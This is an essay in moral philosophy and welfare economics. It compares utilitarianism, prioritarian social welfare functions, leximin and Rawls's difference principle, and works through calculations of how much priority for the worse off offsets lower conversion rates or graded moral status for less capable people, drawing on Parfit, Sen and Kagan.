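# Priority for the worst off as a correction for ranking people by capability

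## What do the three rules say, and what are they meant to correct?

Many moral philosophers and welfare economists hold that improving someone's life matters more when that person is badly off. They have turned this idea into rules for comparing distributions, that is, for deciding which of several ways people's lives could go is better overall. The best known are the American philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, the formulas called prioritarian social welfare functions, and a rule called leximin. Their common rival is utilitarianism, which holds that the better outcome is the one with more total well-being.

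A case from the philosopher Thomas Nagel shows why someone might want an alternative to comparing totals. A parent has two children, one healthy and happy, the other with a painful disability. The family could move to a city, where the second child would get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the first child would flourish. Nagel stipulates that the suburb would benefit the first child substantially more than the city would benefit the second. Derek Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, put figures on the choice: 20 for the first child and 10 for the second in the city, 25 and 9 in the suburb. A utilitarian would choose the suburb because its total is 34, compared with 30 for the city. The disabled child loses out because helping him produces less benefit, even though nobody in the story thinks he matters less.

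That pattern is one form of capability-ranked concern, which is any rule under which a person's interests count for less, or get less, the lower that person's cognitive or practical ability. (Ability here is much narrower than capability in Amartya Sen's sense, which covers what a person is able to do and be.) A cruder form multiplies each person's well-being by an explicit status weight, s, which is lower for less able people, before adding up the total. In Nagel's case s is 1 for both children, and the problem comes from the conversion rate, c, which is the well-being a person gets from a given amount of resources. A rule that maximises total well-being tends to direct resources away from people with a low c. The discount can also come from data. When developers train a machine on a record of people's preferences, those who leave few or erratic traces in the record have less influence on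 what the machine learns.

### The rules

All of these rules except Rawls's start from a well-being level, u, for each person, which is a number for how well that person's life goes, usually over the whole lifetime. The numbers have to be comparable between people, or nobody could say whether the child at 9 or the child at 25 was worse off. Finding the worst off only requires ranking people's levels. Utilitarians and prioritarians also have to compare gains, so Parfit stipulated that a rise from 99 to 100 benefits a person as much as a rise from 9 to 10. He warned that such figures make the facts seem more precise than they are. The units cannot be money or hours of care. The same money usually does more for a person who has little, so a policy of giving it to the poor may simply be utilitarian.

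Utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of the levels:

W = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ

A prioritarian function puts each level through a transformation, g, before adding:

W = g(u₁) + g(u₂) + … + g(uₙ)

On the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025), g has to be strictly increasing, so that more well-being always raises the score, and strictly concave, so that each further unit raises it by less. Many functions fit that description. The standard choice is the Atkinson family:

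g(u) = u^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or g(u) = ln u when γ = 1

The priority parameter, γ, sets how quickly the weight on a gain falls as well-being rises. A small gain to someone at level u is weighted in proportion to u^(−γ). At γ = 1, a gain to a person at 10 counts four times as much as the same gain to a person at 40, and at γ = 2 it counts sixteen times as much. At γ = 0, every gain has the same weight and the formula reduces to utilitarianism. Because the weights depend on ratios, the levels must be positive and the scale needs a meaningful zero, which are demanding requirements for a measure of how well a life goes.

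γ also determines how far one of two people who start at the same level may fall if the other can rise without limit. If γ is below 1, a large enough gain to the second person can make up for the first falling all the way to zero. If γ = 2, no gain to the second person makes up for the first falling below half the starting level.

The philosopher John Broome has questioned whether the prioritarian formula adds anything. If we relabel the transformed numbers as well-being levels, the prioritarian ranking becomes a utilitarian one. The usual reply is that the measure of well-being has to be plausible independently of the ranking it produces, and that with any such measure the two views rank some outcomes differently. That seems right, but it makes prioritarianism depend on there being an independent measure.

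Maximin ranks outcomes only by the level of the worst-off person. Leximin also starts with the worst off, but if they do equally well in two outcomes, it compares the second worst off, then the third, and so on. The prioritarian ranking approaches leximin as γ grows without limit but never matches it exactly, because no formula that gives each outcome a single score can reproduce the leximin order when well-being can take any value on a continuous scale.

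Rawls's difference principle requires social and economic inequalities to work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged members of society. It resembles maximin, and economists long treated the two as the same. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice*, they took some time to realise that Rawls applied the principle to primary goods and not to well-being. Primary goods are things that any citizen would want whatever their plan of life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* lists them as rights and liberties, powers and opportunities, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect, by which Rawls meant institutions that give people confidence in their own standing and aims. The principle is also narrower in scope than the other rules. It governs the basic institutions of a society, compares the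 prospects of representative people in different social positions, and ranks below equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity. Rawls did not intend it for a parent choosing where to live, and whether his least advantaged group includes people with severe disabilities is disputed.

The table applies each rule to four outcomes for three people. For the difference principle, the figures stand for the primary goods that three social groups can expect, with liberties and opportunities equal throughout.

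| Rule | A: 4, 30, 60 | B: 9, 24, 40 | C: 10, 12, 50 | D: 10, 20, 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 1st (94) | 2nd (73) | 3rd (72) | 4th (55) |
| Prioritarian, γ = 1 | 2nd (8.88) | 1st (9.06) | 3rd (8.70) | 4th (8.52) |
| Prioritarian, γ = 2 | 4th (−0.300) | 1st (−0.178) | 3rd (−0.203) | 2nd (−0.190) |
| Maximin | 4th (4) | 3rd (9) | joint 1st (10) | joint 1st (10) |
| Leximin | 4th | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |
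| Difference principle | 4th | 3rd | joint 1st | joint 1st |

Outcome A has by far the largest total, but it drops from first place to last as γ goes from 0 to 2. Outcome D has the smallest total, but it ranks first from γ = 3 upwards. By γ = 5 the prioritarian order is the same as leximin's. Prioritarianism therefore determines little about the ranking unless γ is specified, and two prioritarians can disagree with each other more than one of them disagrees with a utilitarian.

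### Four axioms

Economists sort such rules by the axioms, or general conditions, they satisfy. The least controversial is the Pareto principle, which says that an outcome is better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. The Pigou–Dalton principle, named after the economists Arthur Pigou and Hugh Dalton, says that moving well-being from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement, provided that one gains exactly what the other loses, the gap between them shrinks and nobody else's level changes. Separability requires that the ranking of two outcomes not depend on the levels of people who are equally well off in both. Continuity requires that if one outcome is better than another, it stays better after a small enough change in everyone's level.

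| Rule | Pareto | Pigou–Dalton | Separability | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Prioritarian functions (γ > 0) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maximin | No | No | No | Yes |
| Leximin | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Utilitarianism fails Pigou–Dalton because a pure transfer does not change the total. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, moving from (10, 2, 25, 5) to (7, 5, 25, 5) takes 3 units from the first person and gives them to the second, and both outcomes total 42.

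Maximin ignores any change that leaves the lowest level the same. If the middle person in outcome C rises from 12 to 20 and the other two stay where they are, the minimum is still 10, so under maximin nothing has improved. The same is true if the extra 8 units come from the person at 50, which means maximin also violates Pigou–Dalton. It violates separability too, because the level of an unaffected person can change the ranking. Maximin prefers (5, 5) to (10, 3), but if a third person at level 1 is added to both, the two tie. Leximin fixes all of these problems but violates continuity. It ranks outcome D above C, but if D's lowest level were reduced by even a millionth of a unit, C would rank higher. The difference principle in its simple form gives the same answers as maximin, with primary goods in place of well-being. Rawls also stated a version with leximin's tie-breaking, though he mostly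 used the simple one.

Prioritarian functions are the only ones in the table that satisfy every condition, and this doesn't depend on which functions the table includes. Among rankings that depend impartially on well-being levels and satisfy Pareto, any that also meets the other three conditions must be prioritarian. The result is strong for anyone who accepts the axioms, but it leaves γ open. Pigou–Dalton is a weak demand, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, because it covers only even transfers, in which one person gains exactly what another loses. It doesn't cover the choice facing Nagel's parent, where the first child would have to give up 5 units for the second to gain 1.

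"Impartially" in that result refers to a further axiom, anonymity, under which an outcome is neither better nor worse if two people swap levels. An explicit status weight violates this axiom. If one person's well-being has a weight of 0.5 and the other's has a weight of 1, the levels (10, 20) score 25 but (20, 10) score 20. Every rule in the table, including utilitarianism, satisfies anonymity, so none of them in its standard form allows an explicit discount on the well-being of less able people. But anonymity doesn't correct for differences in conversion rates, so a utilitarian can treat the two children impartially and still move to the suburb.

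### Priority and equality

Nagel called the move to the city an egalitarian decision. Parfit thought that this treated two ideas as one. Someone who values equality thinks it bad in itself that some people are worse off than others, and can favor the city because the gap between the children is smaller there, at 10 units rather than 16 in the suburb. On what Parfit named the Priority View, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, so a person who holds this view can reach the same decision without considering the gap.

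Without the healthy sibling, the reason based on equality disappears, but the reason based on priority is as strong as before. Parfit suspected that Nagel would find the treatment just as urgent for an only child. If so, Nagel was using the language of equality to express a belief about priority. Parfit compared being worse off to living high on a mountain, where people find it harder to breathe and would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. The two views also differ if the first child's level falls to 10 and nobody gains. On the Priority View this change is in no way better, but someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself must think it is better in one way.

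When γ, the priority given to the worse off, is 1, the suburb still wins. The city overtakes it only at a γ of about 1.88. Under maximin and leximin the city wins, 10 against 9, and it would still win if the suburb offered the first child 2,500. Parfit gave no figure for how much priority the worse off should get. He said that sufficient benefits to the better off could outweigh benefits to the worse off, and that deciding what is sufficient takes judgement.

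Egalitarians and prioritarians differ more clearly in their reasons than in their rankings. Any impartial ranking of well-being levels that satisfies Pareto, Pigou–Dalton and continuity can also be written as total well-being minus some measure of inequality. An egalitarian who uses the right measure could therefore rank every case as a prioritarian does, but for different reasons.

In *Relative Priority*, Lara Buchak defends a position between the two. She denies that inequality is bad in itself, but she gives extra weight to people for being worse off than others, whatever their absolute level. Her rule multiplies each person's well-being by a weight that depends on their rank, then adds the results. If the weights are 5, 3 and 1, starting with the worst off, three people at 100, 200 and 300 score 1,400 in total, and three people all at 200 score 1,800.

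Her use of rank weights violates separability, the principle that people unaffected by a choice should not affect which option is better. Suppose the weights are 3, 2 and 1, from worst off to best off, and the question is whether to take 10 units from someone at 100 to give 4 to someone at 50. The transfer is an improvement if an unaffected third person is at 70, but not if that person is at 10. Parfit made a similar objection to average utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the highest average well-being. On that view, research on how well the ancient Egyptians lived would be relevant to whether one should have a child. Larry Temkin, who defends equality, is untroubled by such results. He imagines space travellers who can divert a mineral-rich asteroid to a planet, and thinks they should sacrifice more to do it if the people there are worse off than everyone else in the universe.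 A prioritarian can answer that the asteroid does the same amount of good either way, and that if others are even worse off, it is regrettable that the asteroid cannot go to them.

### Why give priority at all?

Utilitarians have a reason to help people who have little, since resources usually do less for those who already have plenty. Parfit pointed out that this is only a generalisation about the world. Sometimes the better off gain more from the same resources, and then a utilitarian must give the resources to them. People with low conversion rates lose out in this way. Parfit proposed instead that each further unit of well-being matters less morally, much as economists hold that each further unit of money benefits a person less. Because this is a moral claim, it still holds when someone converts resources badly. Its support comes mostly from how people react to cases like Nagel's, and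 not everyone reacts alike. It can be proved that anyone who thinks the larger gain should win in every conflict between two people is committed to utilitarianism.

The legal scholar Matthew Adler tries to get further by appealing to claims. Each person has a claim in favour of whichever outcome is better for them, and when two people's claims conflict and nobody else is affected, the better outcome is the one backed by the stronger claim. In a Pigou–Dalton transfer, the two people stand to gain or lose the same amount, so if how well off they are affects the strength of their claims at all, it can only favour the worse off. Nearly all of the argument's force depends on the assumption that how well off people are does affect their claims, which a utilitarian will reject. The argument also covers only equal stakes, so where the worse-off person stands to gain less, as in Nagel's case, Adler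 still needs to say how far being worse off makes up for a smaller gain.

Other arguments start from what people would choose if they did not know who they were going to be. The economist John Harsanyi imagined a chooser with an equal chance of ending up in anyone's position. If this chooser maximises expected well-being, they will rank societies by their members' average well-being, which for a fixed population is utilitarianism. Rawls placed his choosers behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides every particular fact about themselves, and he did not let them assume equal odds. He argued that they should follow maximin because they have no sound basis for estimating probabilities, they could live with even the worst position under his principles, and the worst position under utilitarian principles might be intolerable. He later relied mainly on the second and third reasons.

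Harsanyi replied that maximin is irrational as a rule for gambles. Rawls himself had given an example. Offered one ticket that pays either 0 or n and another that pays either 1/n or 1, someone following maximin takes the second, however large n is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls's defence was that nobody gets to choose the basic structure of society twice. Even someone who likes gambling has reason to insure against being born into a society that forbids it. This argument works well for basic liberties and a decent minimum. It less clearly supports the difference principle, because people who care little about gains above an acceptable minimum have little reason to insist that the minimum be as high as possible. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) called maximin as a standard of fairness and maximin as a rule for uncertain choices "two very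 different things", and set out to give reasons for the first without relying on the second.

A chooser behind the veil can be more cautious than Harsanyi's and less cautious than Rawls's. Buchak has argued that the chooser should give extra weight to the possibility of ending up badly off, which leads to her rank weights. If the chooser is instead cautious in the sense of valuing each further unit of their own prospective well-being a little less, the same set-up yields a prioritarian function. The result depends on the attitude to risk that the philosopher gives the chooser, and that attitude needs its own defence.

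## How much priority cancels a discount on the less capable?

Anyone who accepts some priority for the worse off still has to say how much, and the answer matters a lot for a disabled person. In the standard example, from the lecture *Equality of What?*, the economist Amartya Sen (1979) imagined dividing a fixed income between two people. One is disabled and gets half as much utility (well-being) from any income as the other, whom Sen called a "pleasure-wizard".

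A utilitarian looks for the division of income that produces the highest total well-being. If incomes start out equal, the wizard would gain about twice as much from an extra pound as the disabled person would lose by giving it up, so transferring the pound raises the total. Further transfers keep raising it until the wizard's returns have diminished so far that an extra pound would benefit both equally. The disabled person then has less income and also gets less well-being from any given amount of it.

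Richard Hare thought that giving equal weight to everyone's equal interests leads to utilitarianism, and John Harsanyi thought that only utilitarianism avoids unfair discrimination between equally urgent needs. Sen replied that "equal weight" is ambiguous. If everybody turned income into well-being in the same way, an equal division would equalise both people's well-being and what each would gain from a further pound, so a utilitarian would recommend it. Sen called this "egalitarianism by serendipity". When people differ, a division that equalises their well-being usually doesn't equalise their gains from a further pound, and vice versa, and the demand for equal weight doesn't settle which matters.

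Sen added some qualifications that people often miss. Someone can have less well-being than others at every income and still gain more from the next pound. For example, a person who needs a wheelchair and can't afford one may be worse off than a neighbour with the same income but gain more from another thousand pounds, so a utilitarian would give the disabled person more. Sen's objection applies to people who, when income is divided equally, both have less well-being and would gain less from extra income. It also requires, as prioritarianism does, a measure of well-being that doesn't already have the moral answer built into it.

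### The Weak Equity Axiom

Sen had asked for more than this in earlier work. His Weak Equity Axiom of 1973 requires that if one person is worse off than another whenever their incomes are equal, the best division of a fixed total gives the first person more income. Matsuyama, in *Equality of Capabilities and the Weak Equity Axiom*, quotes a milder version from 1974, which requires only that the first person get no less. Utilitarianism violates both versions in the case of the pleasure-wizard.

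Despite its name, the axiom is strong, because it applies however little the worse-off person benefits from income. Suppose one person's well-being is 4 plus a hundredth of the square root of their income, and another's is 5 plus the whole square root. The first is worse off whenever their incomes are equal, so even the milder version requires that they get at least 50 of 100 available units. Few people would insist on giving the first person 50 units instead of none when this raises their well-being from 4 to 4.07 and lowers the second person's from 15 to 12.07.

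The philosopher James Griffin criticised the axiom in a 1978 paper, and Sen called the critique "telling" in the Stanford lecture. Sen conceded that the axiom makes the disadvantaged person's claim override the claim of the person who would gain more, and that rejecting utilitarianism does not require so strong an assumption. A view that gives some weight to both claims already conflicts with maximising the total. That concession seems right, but it leaves open how much weight the disadvantaged person's claim should have, which prioritarian functions specify numerically.

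### Dividing 100 units

Suppose there are 100 units of some resource to divide, and that a person with x units has well-being

u = c√x

The conversion rate, c, is 1 for the less capable person and 2 for the other, as in Sen's example. The square root gives both of them diminishing returns. One further unit adds about c/(2√x) to a person's well-being, and a prioritarian multiplies that gain by u^(−γ). The moral value of the next unit is therefore

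(c√x)^(−γ) × c/(2√x) = ½ c^(1−γ) x^(−(1+γ)/2)

In the best division this value is the same for both people, since otherwise moving a little from one to the other would be an improvement. Setting the two values equal and solving for x shows that each person's share is proportional to

c^(2(1−γ)/(1+γ))

At γ = 0, the utilitarian case, the exponent is 2, so the shares are in the ratio 1 to 4 and the less capable person gets 20. At γ = 1 the exponent is 0 and each person gets 50. As γ grows, the exponent approaches −2 and the less capable person's share approaches 80. This limit is the leximin division, in which both people have the same level of well-being.

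The middle columns of the table show this case. In the last column, a fixed shortfall replaces the difference in conversion rates. Here c is 1 for both people, but one has 5 extra units of well-being whatever their share. The other might have chronic pain that no amount of money relieves.

| Rule | Share at half the conversion rate | Resulting well-being (less capable, more capable) | Share with a fixed shortfall of 5 |
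|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism (γ = 0) | 20.0 | 4.5, 17.9 | 50.0 |
| γ = 0.5 | 38.6 | 6.2, 15.7 | 59.5 |
| γ = 1 | 50.0 | 7.1, 14.1 | 64.8 |
| γ = 2 | 61.4 | 7.8, 12.4 | 70.5 |
| γ = 5 | 71.6 | 8.5, 10.7 | 76.5 |
| Leximin | 80.0 | 8.9, 8.9 | 83.1 |

A low conversion rate affects the calculation in two ways. It makes each gain smaller, which counts against the less capable person, and it keeps that person's level down, which increases the weight on the gain. At γ = 1 these effects cancel exactly. The reason is easiest to see in the logarithmic form of the rule, where the score for each person is

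ln(c√x) = ln c + ½ ln x

The conversion rate is now a constant added to the score, so it doesn't affect how to divide the resource. This holds whether one person's conversion rate is half the other's or a hundredth of it. It also holds for functions other than the square root, as long as the disadvantage multiplies the well-being the resource would otherwise produce.

Setting γ = 1 cancels the discount on resources, but the less capable person still ends up with half the other's well-being, the same ratio as under equal incomes in Sen's example. In general, the more capable person's well-being is 2^(2/(1+γ)) times the other's. This ratio falls from 4 at γ = 0 towards 1 as γ rises, but never reaches 1 at any finite γ. Setting γ = 1 is therefore enough for someone who thinks justice means equal shares, but removing the gap in well-being requires leximin. In this example, the milder version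 of the Weak Equity Axiom holds when γ is at least 1, and the original holds only when γ is greater than 1. Lower levels of priority also help the less capable person, whose share of resources at γ = 0.5 is still less than equal but almost double the utilitarian share.

A fixed shortfall is easier to deal with. When their shares are equal, both people gain equally from a further unit, so a utilitarian divides the resource evenly and does nothing about the shortfall. A prioritarian gives more weight to the gain of the person with the shortfall, who is at a lower level, so that person gets more than half whenever γ is above zero. At γ = 0.1, their share is 52.5.

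### What the figure of 1 depends on

Most real disabilities probably combine the two kinds of disadvantage, and then the γ that produces equal shares is neither 0 nor 1. With two people it can be found from their positions at the equal division. If m stands for the well-being each would get from one more unit, and the second person is the more capable, then equal shares are best when

γ = ln(m₂/m₁) / ln(u₂/u₁)

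The numerator measures how much more the second person would gain, and the denominator measures how much better off that person already is. In Sen's example both ratios are 2, so γ is 1. With a fixed shortfall the gains are equal, so the numerator is zero. The problem case for the Weak Equity Axiom has a gain ratio of 100 and a level ratio of only about 3, so justifying equal shares would require a γ of 4.2. In Nagel's example the family's choice is between two fixed options, so the formula is only approximate. The healthy child would gain five times as much and is a little under two and a half times as well off, which gives a γ of about 1.87, compared with the exact value of 1.88.

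Suppose the pleasure-wizard has both advantages, the doubled conversion rate and 5 units of well-being that don't depend on income. The wizard's higher level strengthens the disabled person's claim, and a γ of 0.7 is enough for equal shares. If instead both people have those 5 units, perhaps from friendships, the required γ rises to 1.5. It rises even though the disabled person's conversion rate is unchanged, because adding the same amount to both levels brings them proportionally closer together, and the prioritarian weights depend on the ratio between the levels.

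The result that γ = 1 cancels a low conversion rate is seriously limited because it assumes that someone with no resources has zero well-being, so that a disability scales down everything that makes life good. If much of what makes a life good doesn't depend on resources, offsetting a disability that affects only the use of resources requires a γ above 1. A prioritarian who chooses γ = 1 because it looks neutral is therefore also taking a position on what counts as zero well-being.

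The other figures depend on how quickly returns diminish. If well-being rose with the fourth root of the resource, the less capable person would get 28 under utilitarianism and 94 under leximin, with equal shares at γ = 1 as before. Matsuyama works through a case without diminishing returns, using Sen's capability measure, which looks at what people are able to do and be. In this case, one person's options expand half as fast as the other's as they receive more of a good, so equalising their options gives the disadvantaged person two-thirds of the good. If well-being rises with the square root instead, making up for the same disadvantage takes four-fifths, because each extra unit helps the less capable person less as their share grows.

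All of these calculations also assume that the total is fixed, that the resource is perfectly divisible, and that whoever divides it knows each person's true conversion rate. When people differ only in their conversion rates, adding more people would shrink everyone's share under a prioritarian rule without changing the ratio between any two shares. If someone has a fixed shortfall, adding people would also change the ratio in that person's favour. The calculations also assume that the less capable person is worse off at equal shares, which may not be true of, say, a disabled person with an unusually cheerful disposition. If someone gets less from resources but is no worse off, the level ratio is 1 and no finite γ will bring that person up to an equal share.

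### Does moral status rise with capability?

An explicit status weight, s, would add a second discount to the one in Sen's example. The anonymity axiom rules out such weights, so anyone who uses one has to explain why two people's well-being should not be interchangeable.

The most developed argument for discounting the less capable is about animals. Shelly Kagan makes it in his book *How to Count Animals, More or Less* and summarises it in his essay *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*. The features that give a creature moral standing come in degrees, so unless something prevents it, he argues, we should expect creatures with more of those features to count for more. A dog would then count for more than a fish, and a person for more than a dog. His opponents, whom he calls unitarians, believe that equal pains are equally bad whoever feels them.

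This argument also applies to differences among humans. Kagan accepts that humans with cognitive impairments so severe that they are not persons, in the philosophical sense, would have a lower status than other humans. But he thinks their status is higher than that of animals with similar minds, because they could have been persons. The argument also seems to imply that ordinary adults differ slightly in status, because their psychological capacities differ. Kagan is fairly comfortable treating these differences as too small to matter in practice. For readers who aren't, he adds that moral rules have to suit people with limited knowledge and motivation, who would make constant mistakes if they had to place every creature on a fine scale. The best rules would therefore have only a few levels of status, perhaps half a dozen, with all ordinary adults on the same one. He leaves open where severely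 impaired humans would go, and allows that only the most extreme cases might rank lower.

Even the leading defender of graded status does not want to give people steadily less weight as their ability declines. The chapter *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* (2021) reports that hardly anyone in Western liberal societies now challenges the equal status of adults without severe cognitive impairments. It contrasts this with Aristotle's defence of slavery, which rested on the claim that some people lacked the capacity for deliberation and foresight.

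Few contemporary philosophers deny full moral status to people with mild or moderate cognitive disabilities. The dispute is about a much smaller group, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* describes as people whose disabilities limit or prevent the development of attributes such as self-consciousness and practical reasoning. It is uncertain who, if anyone, belongs to this group. Eva Kittay has argued that there is no reason to assume anyone does. Jeff McMahan thinks it very likely that some people do, because the brain develops gradually and its development can stop early. Assessments can also miss the abilities of people who don't speak, so a status weight based on measured capacity would carry any measurement errors into the moral ranking.

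### Thresholds

The usual alternative to graded status is that capacity matters only up to a point, and everyone above that point has equal status. Rawls compared this to being inside a circle, where points near the edge are inside just as much as the centre is. Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Superhuman Moral Standing*, describes the threshold as a level of capacity that is "good enough", and notes that this fits ordinary attitudes well, since we don't normally think that more rational or more creative people deserve greater consideration. David DeGrazia has discussed an intermediate view, in which status rises with capacity and levels off once a being is a person, and McMahan has considered another, with two flat levels and a slope between them.

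Critics say that the position of any threshold is arbitrary. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* develops this objection most fully. If full status begins at a certain degree of cognitive ability, a being just below that degree counts for much less than one just above it, even though the two are almost exactly alike, and it is hard to see what could justify the difference. Many philosophers reply that the boundary is merely vague, like the one between short and tall people. The paper answers that a vague zone has edges of its own, where the same problem recurs, and that vagueness is harder to accept when so much depends on which side a being is on.

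Comparing moral status to other things with sharp boundaries doesn't help much. Water can be more or less cold but freezes at a definite temperature, and physics explains why. An examination board's rules explain why 50% is a pass. According to the paper, nothing comparable explains why moral status should start at a given degree of rationality. Kagan's handful of levels would face the same objection.

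The paper keeps thresholds but makes the step at each one small, so that large differences in status occur only between beings whose capacities are far apart. This is uncomfortable for people who believe both that all persons are equal and that persons matter far more than animals. If a three-year-old is just above a threshold and a dolphin is just below it, the child can count for only a little more than the dolphin. If an adult has the same status as the child, the adult can't count for vastly more than the dolphin either. The paper gives up the superiority of persons over animals to keep persons equal to one another. Someone more attached to that superiority could keep it instead, but would have to accept that some humans count for less than others.

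A threshold's effect on the division of resources depends on which people it puts on the same level. If all the people concerned are above it, s is the same for each of them and drops out of the calculation, so the earlier results stand. If one of them is below it, the size of the step determines how much additional priority that person needs.

### Adding the weight to the formula

A steadily rising status weight is still worth putting into the calculation, as a worst case. Let s = c^α, so that the conversion rate stands in for capability and α sets how steeply status rises with it. With α = 0 everyone has the same status, and with α = 1 a person with half the conversion rate has half the status. If the weight multiplies each person's well-being after the prioritarian transformation, the rule maximises the sum of s × g(u), and each share is proportional to

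c^(2(1+α−γ)/(1+γ))

Equal shares now require γ = 1 + α. For α = 1, Sen's disabled person would get about 6 units out of 100 at γ = 0, 33 at γ = 1 and 50 at γ = 2. At γ = 2, one unit of γ offsets the low conversion rate and the other offsets the low status. Priority can also offset a step in status at a threshold. In an illustration from the paper on arbitrariness, a being just above the threshold has a status of 10 and one just below it has a status of 4. If those were two people, and the lower one also had half the conversion rate, equal shares would require a γ of about 2.3.

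Priority can cancel the discount only because the person with the lower status is also worse off. Suppose that two people have the same conversion rate but one has half the status. At equal shares they are equally well off, so a prioritarian has no reason to favour either, and the status weight favours the person with the higher status. Raising γ increases the lower-status person's share from 20 at γ = 0 to 33 at γ = 1 and 39 at γ = 2, but no finite value brings it to 50. Leximin does, because it compares levels of well-being without weighing one person's gain against another's, so a multiplier on the value of gains has no effect.

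It would be natural to conclude that leximin is immune to status weights. That is true only if the weight stays outside the transformation.

### Dividing well-being by status

Kagan wants status to enter at an earlier stage because of what priority would otherwise imply. He assumes that most animals have far less well-being than most people. If a mouse has the same moral status as a person, then a prioritarian should regard mice as extremely badly off and give their interests great priority. Kagan finds that absurd, and mentions a policy of leaving expensive cheeses around for mice to eat. Crummett (2021) explains in *Humans, Elves, and Greenland Sharks* that Kagan keeps principles like priority and still applies them to animals, but makes them sensitive to status.

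For the view that everyone should have enough, Kagan suggests setting a much lower baseline of well-being for a mouse than for a person. If baselines fall in proportion to status, this is equivalent to dividing each creature's well-being by its status and comparing the results with a single baseline. A creature with half a person's status and a well-being of 5 would count as being at 10. Applied to priority, the same division treats a creature of low status as better off than it is. In *Hierarchy and the Value of Outcomes*, a chapter of *How to Count Animals*, Kagan says that a creature of lower status has a weaker distributive claim than a person at the same level of well-being. He treats the details as unsettled and points out problems for his modified version of the priority view.

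If leximin equalises well-being divided by status, it gives much less to people of lower status. Suppose two people have the same conversion rate, but one has half the other's status. The person with higher status must then have twice the well-being, which takes four times the resources with square-root returns. The person with lower status gets 20 out of 100, exactly what a utilitarian with an explicit status weight would give. Sen's disabled person also loses if half the conversion rate brings half the status. Dividing by status cancels the disadvantage, so leximin no longer compensates for it, and that person's share falls from 80 to 50.

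The table compares ways of including the weight for two people with equal conversion rates. Each figure is the share, out of 100, that goes to the person with half the other's status.

| Where status enters | γ = 0 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | Leximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside: s × g(u) | 20 | 33 | 39 | 50 |
| Inside, multiplying: g(s × u) | 20 | 50 | 61 | 80 |
| Inside, dividing: g(u/s) | 80 | 50 | 39 | 20 |
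| Gains weighted by s, priority set by u/s | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The second row uses what the research organisation Rethink Priorities calls status-adjusted welfare, which is welfare weighted by moral status. Adding it up makes sense if one believes in a hierarchy. In a strongly prioritarian rule it backfires, because marking down a person's well-being makes them look worse off and so gives them more priority. Leximin would give the person of lower status 80. Dividing has the opposite problem, going wrong at low values of γ because it inflates a person's gains along with their level. At γ = 0 the person of lower status again gets 80, which no believer in hierarchy could want.

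The rule in the last row avoids both defects by using status twice, once to reduce the value of a gain and once to decide how badly off its recipient is. This is one way to combine two of Kagan's views, since Brouwer and van der Deijl (2020), in *All Animals are Equal, but Some More than Others?*, report that he also takes well-being itself to be worth less in beings with lesser psychological capacities. The person of half status then gets 20 at every level of priority. The utilitarian division with a status weight already leaves that person with half the other's well-being, and the adjusted measure treats this as equality, so neither person counts as worse off and extra priority changes nothing. The amount stays constant at every level of priority only with square-root returns, but leximin would leave that person with half the other's well-being under any returns.

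For people of low capability, whether we divide well-being by status therefore matters more than how large γ is. Kagan's argument for adjusting the principles rests on the intuition that it is absurd to see the gap between mice and people as an injustice. Brouwer and van der Deijl reject his claim that equal status would demand too much of us. Crummett, who cites them, points out that we can usually do far more for a person than for a mouse, and that large enough benefits can outweigh priority. This reply is weaker when γ is larger. If a person's well-being is 100 and a mouse's is 1, we should help the person only if they would gain more than 100 times as much as the mouse at γ = 1, or more than 10,000 times as much at γ = 2. The reply fails under leximin, because no gain to the person can outweigh a gain to the mouse.

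Crummett's main objection doesn't depend on γ. He imagines elves who have the same mental capacities as humans, and so the same status on Kagan's view, but live many times longer. Readers of fantasy don't conclude that society should heavily favour humans to make up for their short lives. Crummett's explanation is that people tend to overlook inequalities that come from nature and not from anyone's actions. The argument for hierarchy then fails whether or not they are right to do so. If they are right, the gap between mice and people is no injustice even if mice have equal status. If they are wrong, the intuition about mice is unreliable. This seems to me a strong objection to using the intuition as evidence for a status weight. A drawback of the first option is that a principle that sets natural inequalities aside would also set aside the many severe cognitive disabilities that come from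 nature.

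## Are the least capable also the worst off?

Sen's disabled man benefits from priority only because he is worse off than the pleasure-wizard. Whether less capable people are usually worse off depends on what makes a life go well.

Philosophers disagree about what makes someone well off. Hedonists think it is feeling happy. Others think it is getting what one wants, or having certain goods, such as friendship and knowledge, that are worth having whether or not one wants them. Sen proposed looking at what people are able to do and be. A person can rank near the top on one of these measures and at the bottom on another, and this happens most often to people with the most limited abilities.

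### Happiness and satisfied desires

Late in his Stanford lecture, Sen changed one detail of his example. The man is still disabled and still gets less than other people from each extra pound, but he is no worse off than they are. Perhaps he has a jolly disposition, or low aspirations, or expects a reward in the afterlife. Leximin had favoured him because his utility was low, so it now does little for him.

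Cheerfulness lowers the man's share under the rules that favour the worst off. With 100 units of income to divide, square-root returns and half the wizard's conversion rate, he got 80 units under leximin. Suppose cheerfulness adds 7.1 units to his well-being whatever his income, just enough to bring him level with the wizard when each has 50. His share then falls to 50 under leximin, and from 50 to about 30 at γ = 1. If cheerfulness adds 10 units of well-being, leximin gives him only 36. A utilitarian gives him 20 in every case, because a fixed bonus doesn't change what he gains from the next unit of income.

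Desires are no better a guide to who is worst off. A man who has given up hope of walking may have few unmet desires. Sen also mentions people who need champagne and caviar to reach the level of utility that others get from a sandwich and a beer. Leximin on utility would give them extra income. For people with severe cognitive impairments, the result depends on how we measure desire satisfaction. A person who wants only food, company and comfort can score as high as anyone if well-being is the proportion of their desires that are satisfied, but scores low if it is the total amount of desire satisfied. A contented monk would also score low on the total measure, because he has few desires.

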